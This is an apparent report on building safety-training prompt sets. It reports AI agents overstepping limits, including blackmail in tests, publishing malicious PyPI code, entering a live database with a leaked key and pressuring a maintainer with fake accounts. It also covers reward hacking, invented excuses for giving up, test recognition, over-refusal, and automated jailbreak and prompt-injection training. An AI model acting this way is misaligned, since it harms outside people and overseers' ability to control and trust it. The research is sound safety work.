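The researchers now believe that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all the harmlessness training consisted of chats without tool calls. This had worked well enough when people mainly used Claude to chat, but in the blackmail tests the model had a goal and could act on it through tools.

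They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in fiction might. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model seems to have learned safe behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character. The stories used in early training also reduced misbehaviour on their own, although nobody designed them around the tests.

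The rest of the evidence is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that better training answers improved the model's behaviour, but better answers could help whatever caused the misalignment. They also found that misalignment fell during RL, even in a baseline model without the improved early training. In their view, this counts against both alternatives to a coverage gap. But the RL run used only environments that target harmlessness. The drop suggests that those environments weren't teaching the model to blackmail people, but it is little evidence about RL for coding or other skills.

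A further experiment changed which situations the prompts covered. The researchers started with the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some supervised training, and then ran RL with several mixes of harmlessness environments. The original prompts covered a wide range of topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user messages unchanged, added tool definitions, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that would make the harmful request acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present in the conversation.

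Scores on the honeypot tests improved faster when the mix included these altered prompts. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that this "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The second description fits better, since scores improved only somewhat faster during training. The result still supports the idea of a coverage gap, because behaviour in the tests improved even though the prompts became only slightly more like the tests.

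The experiment doesn't show whether the tool definitions or the system prompts made the difference. A system prompt that justifies a harmful request also makes the prompt harder, and training on harder prompts could help even in ordinary chat. Training one model with only the new tools and another with only the new system prompts would separate the two effects.

The Claude 4 case gives curators a reason to check format and tools before adding more topics, because the original prompts already covered varied topics. Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment spread less between advice and code also supports this. But adding formats helped much less than improving the answers.

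### Generating conflicts between principles

Developers can generate difficult situations in bulk instead of waiting for a failure. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a search that used more than 300,000 scenarios, each forcing a choice between values that a specification might require a model to respect at the same time. The researchers gave the scenarios to twelve leading models and looked for those where their responses differed most.

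Responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in high-disagreement scenarios as elsewhere. This makes disagreement a good way to decide what people should read. If 1% of the low-disagreement scenarios involved a violation, someone who read 500 of them would find about five. Reading 500 high-disagreement scenarios instead would turn up about 25 to 65.

Many of the problems were in the specifications. Some principles contradicted each other, some were open to several readings, and some were too coarse to separate a good response from a mediocre one. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the scenarios also exposed needless refusals, even among models trained on the same specification. According to the review, whoever or whatever ranks the answers has to resolve conflicts between principles.

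More prompts won't fix an unclear specification. If the specification doesn't settle whether a model should keep a user's secret or warn a third party, 500 new prompts about secrets will teach the model whatever the judge prefers. A curator can check whether the specification is clear by asking several people to work out the right answer from it alone. If they agree and the model gets it wrong, the training needs more prompts or better grades. If they disagree, someone has to revise the specification first.

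A search based on disagreement also misses failures that all the models share. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed people in the fictional tests, so comparing them with each other might not have singled out those scenarios. The researchers suggest starting the same process from other topics and safety principles, which would widen the search but still cover only conflicts between principles that somebody had already written down.

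### Agents that attacked real systems

In 2026, several models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, under a combination of circumstances that Anthropic had never included in its own alignment tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four of these incidents, all from capture-the-flag exercises, where a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

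In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a package that one of the practice targets was supposed to install, and published the package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. An internal research model went looking for its practice target after that machine shut down on schedule, and broke into someone else's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried repeatedly to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

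After the first discoveries, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven test runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. The company could practically search on this scale because it already knew what it was looking for.

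The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

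### How far a coverage gap explains the attacks

The best evidence for a gap comes from prompts that Anthropic prepared and then left out. The company had built some training environments by adding a legitimate obstacle that made an ordinary task impossible. The model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and there were weak signs that the impossible tasks made the other version lazy. Anthropic chose the version without the environments. It now calls that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, and no longer thinks the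 environments did much to cause laziness.

In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed the RL training from a checkpoint partway through, using a wider range of alignment environments. It then tested this version in 12 simulated scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. A model grader scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst.

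| Version | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint partway through RL | 6 | about 5.2 |
| Continued as Mythos 5 | 4 | about 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | about 2.8 |

The extra environments roughly doubled the improvement over the rest of the training. But they contained rewards as well as prompts, and a model rewarded for finishing tasks could learn from an impossible one to cheat or break rules. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose was also trained with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty, rather than a missing prompt, might have made it less willing to ask whether a target was within its scope.

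The training set did contain some impossible tasks, because faults in some of the computer-use environments made the intended solution unavailable. In these environments, Mythos 5 sometimes invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts, and justified it by saying the website was only a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its RL episodes.

A map that counted only prompts would have shown impossible tasks as covered, even though nobody had included them on purpose and presumably nobody had set their rewards to favour stopping. A useful map would also record the reward for each way of responding. Even so, Anthropic found that this behaviour became less common as training went on, so the faulty tasks don't seem to have steadily strengthened it.

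Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape from a sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to work in. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward-hack carried out the whole attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. If flawed rewards were the main cause, repairing or removing the faulty environments would help more than adding new ones.

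Missing prompts can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, and neither can biased reasoning. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%, although it presumably trained without the impossible-task environments and scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning. The automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use.

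AISI's evidence concerns another possible gap, between short questions and long tasks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident with simulated tools. In a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

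Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question. Anthropic found a similar mismatch in its own incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of its actions one at a time and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

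The model could therefore recognise a real system and say that attacking one was wrong, but it often failed to act on this during a long task. This resembles the Claude 4 case, where training in chat carried over poorly to work with tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They didn't test this, which they say would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

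If they are right, adding harmful chat requests would do little, and the missing prompts would be ones that start in the middle of a long task. Anthropic measured how much a few extra turns can matter by inserting a reminder of the permitted scope shortly before a harmful step. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time after it had worked for three more turns. A coverage map for agents should therefore include how far into the task the model already is, and some prompts should contain earlier mistakes.

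Some of the missing experience is hard to supply. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. It can't safely balance this by letting models in training attack real companies, but it can reward them for behaving as though a simulated system might be real. That again depends on the grades as much as the prompts.

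The developers' own analyses support the view that the missing environments were a contributing cause for Mythos 5, but they don't establish this for the other models. Anthropic hasn't yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in depth. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission, and its attacks mostly stopped when researchers added a notice denying access, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident without new training.

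Anthropic is now making more of its existing tasks impossible and rewarding models for stopping. Its earlier worry about laziness is still a reason to mix in difficult tasks that the model can complete. If most hard tasks in the set were impossible, giving up early would often earn the reward. During training, Mythos 5 invented excuses for giving up in 18.6% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning.

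Checking whether new prompts have closed a gap is becoming harder as models get better at recognising tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in AISI's comparison that didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

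## Training on prompts that try to mislead the model

Ranking coverage gaps by expected failures works for rare situations because their frequency doesn't depend on the model. But people write adversarial prompts to make the model act against its specification, so they look for whatever it handles worst. Suppose a model fails on one kind of request out of 10,000 equally common kinds. Ordinary users would see a failure 0.01% of the time, while an attacker who had found that kind of request would succeed almost every time.

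Training also changes what attackers do, whereas a rare medical question stays the same after the model learns to answer it. When a jailbreak stops working, people try something else, so a fixed set of attacks increasingly consists of ones the model already resists.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank its instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the app developer, the user, and text returned by tools. Across 16 tests, its average score for resisting lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then froze the model and trained an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed as it trained.

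*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on fixed attacks with training on changing ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RL on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them. On a separate test of disguised harmful requests, it still gave harmful answers 51% of the time, down from 74% before training. Training against an attacker that kept learning reduced this to 27%.

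### People as attackers

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models. Each worker received ten assignments, which paired a model with a type of task, and could keep revising an attack. On top of base pay, every assignment added $30 to a pot split among the workers who succeeded at the same pairing, which gave them a reason not to share their methods.

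The workers succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged 52 attempts per assignment against the trained version, up from 33. If OpenAI paid out every pot, the bounty per success rose from about $83 to $256. Successful human attacks become more expensive as the model improves, and a developer who trains on them has to keep buying new ones.

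Ordinary users supply attacks for free. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to find 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in about 16,850 hostile prompts from public chat logs. Software then grouped these uses into about 5,700 distinct types. Such logs offer more variety than a small team could invent, but they too go out of date.

In 2026, OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red and compared it with human red-teamers on prompt injection. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the test scenarios and people broke it in 13%. In the research paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add that an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had a single try and did much better once it could test drafts on the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead probably comes from how easily it can repeat attempts.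 The organisers also fixed the scenarios in advance, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

### Attacks written by models

The simplest automated attacker is a model with no further training. In Guo and colleagues' pipeline, a model without safety guardrails is told which instructions it should get the target to break. It drafts an attack, tries it on the current version of the target, reads the result and revises the draft until it runs out of attempts. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an improving target.

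Training the attacker to break the defender helps further. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared an attacker trained this way with one trained only to write in the right format. On three sets of jailbreaks, the defender that faced the first attacker gave harmful answers 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% for the defender that faced the second.

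However, an attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to repeat itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 86.3% of such an attacker's prompts used a single tactic, even though it started from varied requests. When the defender was trained too, no tactic exceeded 30%. The attacker facing a fixed defender also often changed the meaning of the request it was supposed to disguise. Thousands of prompts that look different can therefore teach the defender little more than how to handle one tactic.

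### Training the attacker and defender together

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defender models. Each round works as follows:

1. Software picks an ordinary task, such as research on the web, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a malicious goal and one place to write, such as a single search result or email.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
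4. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.
7. RL updates both models.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to learn what worked on each one. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

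The computing power needed for this training varies greatly. Paulus and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 16 GPUs for at most 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at an illustrative $3 an hour. Liu and colleagues found that training against an attacker that also learns took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks. GPT-Red used roughly as much computing power as the RL training of one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. A developer can reuse a finished attacker on later models, but it becomes less useful with each defender trained on its attacks.

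Researchers disagree about how to set up the contest between attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles and make the defender's gain the attacker's loss. They prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to it. The proof covers only what the judge counts as harmful, and real training may never reach equilibrium. An automated multi-turn attack still succeeded against their 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time after training, down from 76%.

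Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that writes good attacks on request is itself unsafe. They argue that if the two rewards are exact opposites, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They therefore reward the attacker for getting real help with a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts, succeeded against their seven-billion-parameter defender 7.2% of the time and against Liu and colleagues' model 37.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues themselves measured 18.5% for a model of the same size trained with their method, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. An attack that uses strings people can't read still succeeded against Paulus and colleagues' defender 25.3% of the time, probably because their attacker's training used only readable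 text.

A low failure rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks that were not used in training are a better test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fixed jailbreak tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests that recent models had nearly mastered. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's injections through outside material. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, with safeguards switched on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6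 Sol.

OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved, Fortune (2025) reported. According to ITPro, the company keeps training new versions of its Atlas browser agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed.

In pipelines like these, people choose the tasks, the malicious goals, the places where an attacker may write, the defenders and the rules for a valid attack, but no longer the adversarial prompts. Those prompts don't exist until training is under way, so a curator who wants to influence the result has to do it through the other choices.

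### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

If every prompt in a training set that looks like an attack is harmful, a model can score perfectly on those prompts by refusing anything that looks like an attack. Fiction, role-play and elaborate instructions are common in jailbreaks, but people also use them for harmless purposes. The training set therefore needs some prompts that look adversarial but that the model should answer.

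The standard evidence comes from WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with answers that accompanied *WildTeaming at Scale*. It has four parts:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or subject.
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised with tactics from the chat logs.
- 78,706 harmless requests written with the same tactics.

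The researchers used SFT to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general examples mixed with different parts of the dataset.

| WildJailbreak data in the mix | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Refusals of harmless requests that look like attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
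| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Both plain parts | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Both disguised parts | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on the harmful parts was slightly safer against disguised requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. A standard test of plain borderline prompts would hardly have revealed the problem, since this model refused 10.0% of them and the model trained on all four parts refused 8.8%. The harmless prompts also seem to have helped with safety. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, the model trained on all four parts gave harmful answers 14.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the one trained only on harmful parts, perhaps because it had learned to judge the request itself rather than its style.

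The 250 harmless prompts in the main test came from the same method as the training data, so the drop from 54.4% to 1.6% may overstate the benefit elsewhere. Later work with a newer model found a smaller effect in the same direction. Guo and colleagues included in their training data harmless requests that an attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusals as failures. Leaving these requests out raised average robustness to attacks from 0.941 to 0.957, so a developer who measured only robustness would have dropped them. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in difficult safety conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

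Including harmless prompts in training doesn't always prevent needless refusals. Like Liu and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues drew harmless starting prompts from WildJailbreak and rewarded the attacker for provoking needless refusals. Even so, after training, their Llama model answered 69.9% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, down from 98.8%. Their Qwen model, trained with the same method, still answered 94.4%.

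### Whether good behaviour lasts under pressure

A model may also become resistant to misleading prompts without being trained against attacks. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their trait-based reward for good character also made a model harder to mislead. They put a persona description before the questions in five health and mental-health evaluations. One harmful persona steered the model towards inaccurate, overconfident medical advice.

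Under that persona, the baseline's average score fell by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.119, from 0.455 to about 0.336. With a second harmful persona, which encouraged forbidden answers about mental health, the baseline's score fell by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by 0.032. Both models improved by about 0.09 with a persona that encouraged careful medical advice, so the trait-trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried only two harmful personas and didn't search for wording that would work better against the trait-trained model. The experiment therefore measures resistance to fixed prompts, and an attacker who adapts the wording might overcome that resistance.

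They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall for a model from before RL | Fall for the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

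Both models became worse at health questions, as intended. On the three broader evaluations, scores fell by an average of 0.36 for the comparison model and 0.10 for the trait-trained model, so the bad advice affected the trait-trained model's other behaviour much less.

The comparison model had gone through no RL, whereas the baseline in the persona tests had received the same amount of ordinary RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of RL of any kind might make behaviour harder to change. Repeating the fine-tuning on the ordinary RL baseline would show how much the trait-based reward added. If training does make behaviour last, behaviour learned from mistakes in the reward would presumably last too.

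### Training prompts the model can recognise

A prompt can be difficult and still be easy to recognise as part of training. The signs might include invented company names, tidy model-written phrasing or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. Suppose 98% of the adversarial prompts in a training set have such signs, compared with 5% of similar situations in real use. A model that behaves well only when it sees the signs would get almost the same grades in training as one that always behaves well, but it would behave well in only 5% of those real situations. More prompts from the same generator wouldn't fix this, because they would have the same signs.

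Jagadeesh and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results but don't show that it happened. Related evidence makes it plausible. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes misbehaved mainly around fishing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, behaved worse in situations that didn't resemble them.

One precaution is to make training prompts look like ordinary work. Wallace and colleagues started from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities and changed only one part, so most of each prompt was the same with or without an attack. They also rejected jailbreaks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

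Evaluations on real user traffic can show whether the precaution worked, because those prompts lack the telltale signs of generated ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model gained an average of about 11.5 points on evaluations that didn't use real traffic and 3.6 on those that did. The gap could arise because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the two groups of evaluations also differ in subject and difficulty. The gains on real traffic suggest that at least some of the improvement carries over to ordinary use, though the researchers don't rule out test recognition as a partial explanation.

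A random sample of traffic contains few attacks or serious dilemmas, so OpenAI also builds benchmarks from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled poorly. To test agents, it has to recreate whole tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's work on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

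Realistic tasks don't remove the problem if the model notices that its tools are simulated, as Astra often did in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests. A more direct check would use pairs of prompts that make the same request, one in a real user's words and one rewritten in the style of the training set. If the model behaves better on the rewritten version, it is responding to something in that style, which the curator can then remove from the training prompts or add to ordinary ones.

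## Setting the shares of prompts to refuse and to answer

A model trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts refused more than half of the innocent requests that resembled attacks. Such a model could also refuse plain requests like "How do I blow up a balloon?", which shares most of its words with a request to blow up a house. A curator therefore has to decide how many prompts the model should refuse, how many it should answer, and how many of the second group should look dangerous.

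### Measuring both errors

Refusal behaviour depends on three kinds of training prompt:

- Prompts to refuse ask for something the specification forbids, such as a plan for robbing a casino.
- Ordinary prompts to answer have nothing to do with harm.
- Borderline prompts resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer, like the question about the balloon.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, give the usual definitions of the two measures:

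over-refusal rate = borderline prompts refused / all borderline prompts

correct refusal rate = harmful prompts refused / all harmful prompts

Neither measure is much use alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect correct refusal rate. That rate also counts every non-refusal as a failure, even if the model gave only safe general advice. Many developers therefore check for unsafe compliance, which means an answer that contains forbidden material.

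*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, including prompts that involve words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The safe prompts are used to detect over-refusal, and the unsafe ones help identify models that would answer anything.

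Llama 2, with the system prompt Meta originally recommended, fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. Without that system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, but nearly all of those were questions about the private details of fictional characters, so an overall refusal rate can hide a serious problem with one type of prompt. XSTest consists of single English sentences, so it doesn't test whether a model stops needlessly partway through a long task.

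### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI balanced the two errors. OpenAI used a classifier to select about 6,700 conversations related to sexual content, hate speech, crime and self-harm. Under its policy, the model should refuse most harmful requests briefly, decline requests about self-harm with sympathy, and answer the rest, including borderline ones such as a request to classify a hateful text.

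People labelled 2,679 of the 5,871 training prompts as ones to refuse briefly, 2,679 as ones to answer and 513 as ones to decline with sympathy. Software also labelled the prompts, and people disagreed with 15% of its "answer" labels. The rules used the software's labels, so the shares in training differed somewhat from those in the human labels.

To grade an answer, a model estimates the probability that each of a set of simple statements about it is true. There are 21 statements in all, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains forbidden content". The reward is

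total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a summary of several, and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to every prompt. For a request to refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one that gives the forbidden information. Software then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least one point more than a worse one. With only about 20 weights, this takes minutes on a laptop.

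People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grading model's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on the same safety prompts using answers and ratings from experienced human annotators. Researchers then judged the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Grades used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
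|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The last two rows used the same prompts, so the 12-point difference in over-refusal came from the grades and the example answers. The safety column probably makes the rules look better than they are, because it appears to cover all the answers and about 80% of the test prompts were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, software found unsafe content in 4.0% of answers from the model trained with rules and 0.2% from the one trained with human labels. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the model trained with rules refused 0.5% and the one trained with human labels refused 4.5%.

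Mu and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, and the rules scored higher. But F1 weights both errors equally. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful and 20,000 borderline ones. At the rates measured on WildChat and XSTest, choosing the rules over the human labels would prevent about 800 needless refusals and allow about 38 more unsafe answers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those 38 answers are, and someone has to make that judgement before choosing the shares.

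### The model that refused every harmless prompt

The human-labelled model in that comparison was OpenAI's second attempt. The first attempt refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, so it had a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the failure to the answers that annotators had compared. Each harmful prompt came with a highly rated refusal, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-rated one. The preference model was therefore trained on three good refusals for every bad one, which would lead it to favour refusals everywhere if it couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

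Mu and colleagues fixed this without changing any prompts. For each harmless prompt, they replaced one of the poorer answers with a refusal from a list of about 50 refusals. The next model no longer refused everything, though it still refused 15% of harmless prompts in the human evaluation. A curator who looked only at the prompts would not have noticed the problem, since there were equal numbers to refuse and to answer.

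### What the shares changed and what the grades changed

OpenAI also varied the prompt mix on a smaller model while keeping the rules fixed:

- Training on more of the safety prompts made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most.
- Raising the ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to answer reduced unsafe answers at the cost of more needless refusals.
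- Self-harm prompts were originally about a quarter as common as prompts to answer. Making them equally common improved the style of the sympathetic refusals without harming other safety behaviour.

Changing the grades had a larger effect on over-refusal. When the researchers added the rules to the preference model trained on human safety labels, over-refusal in the smaller model fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, but unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

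The quality of the grading model mattered most for harmless prompts. With the smallest grading model, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless prompts, but only 5% on prompts to refuse. With the largest, these figures were 1.5% and 0.3%. Models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless prompts, while their safety stayed about the same. Adding harmless prompts is a poor remedy when the grader is weak, because it would misjudge many of the new ones too.

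The ratio of prompts therefore works best as a way to choose between wrongly refusing and wrongly answering, as expected if it mainly affects requests the model can't tell apart. Better grades can reduce one error without raising the other as much. The ratio also determines how much practice the model gets at rare kinds of answer, which is probably why the self-harm refusals improved.

### How few safety examples it takes

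Supervised fine-tuning can change refusal behaviour with very little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on 20,000 general examples plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Without the safety examples, a model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2–5% of the total).

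With 2,000 safety examples, only 9% of the set, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The safety examples were all based on red-team questions, and most of the answers were refusals. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the lack of borderline prompts partly caused this. They also found that safety examples written as questions protected less well against harmful instructions than the same requests written as instructions.

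The wording of the answers affects how much safety data a model can be trained on before it becomes overcautious. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four open models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts fixed and used a language model to rewrite the answers. One version contained only a stock refusal, another added the reason for it, and a third gave the reason alone. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on the third version explains that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying "I can't help".

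They later repeated the training with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the average share of harmless lookalike prompts that the four models answered.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49% | 47% | 70% |
| 512 | 39% | 42% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 43% | 63% |
| 2,048 | 30% | 41% | 62% |

When models were trained on stock refusals, increasing the safety data from 256 to 2,048 examples lowered the share of harmless prompts they answered by 19 percentage points. When each refusal came with a reason, the share fell by only about six points. Removing the refusal sentence helped much more than limiting the safety data to 256 examples, since models trained on 2,048 reasons alone still answered more harmless prompts than those trained on 256 refusals.

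Training on the reasons alone, without the refusal sentence, was slightly less safe. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 256 safety examples, removing the refusal sentence left compliance at 2% on one set of harmful requests and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. The versions with and without the sentence did about equally well on four sets of jailbreaks.

Part of the problem seems to be that every refusal begins the same way. Starting each reason with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of harmless prompts that the Llama model answered from 65% to 45%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share from 40% to 55%. In another test, the researchers added refusal sentences only to training answers for prompts containing "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions with that word,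 down from 88%, while its answers to most other kinds of question changed little.

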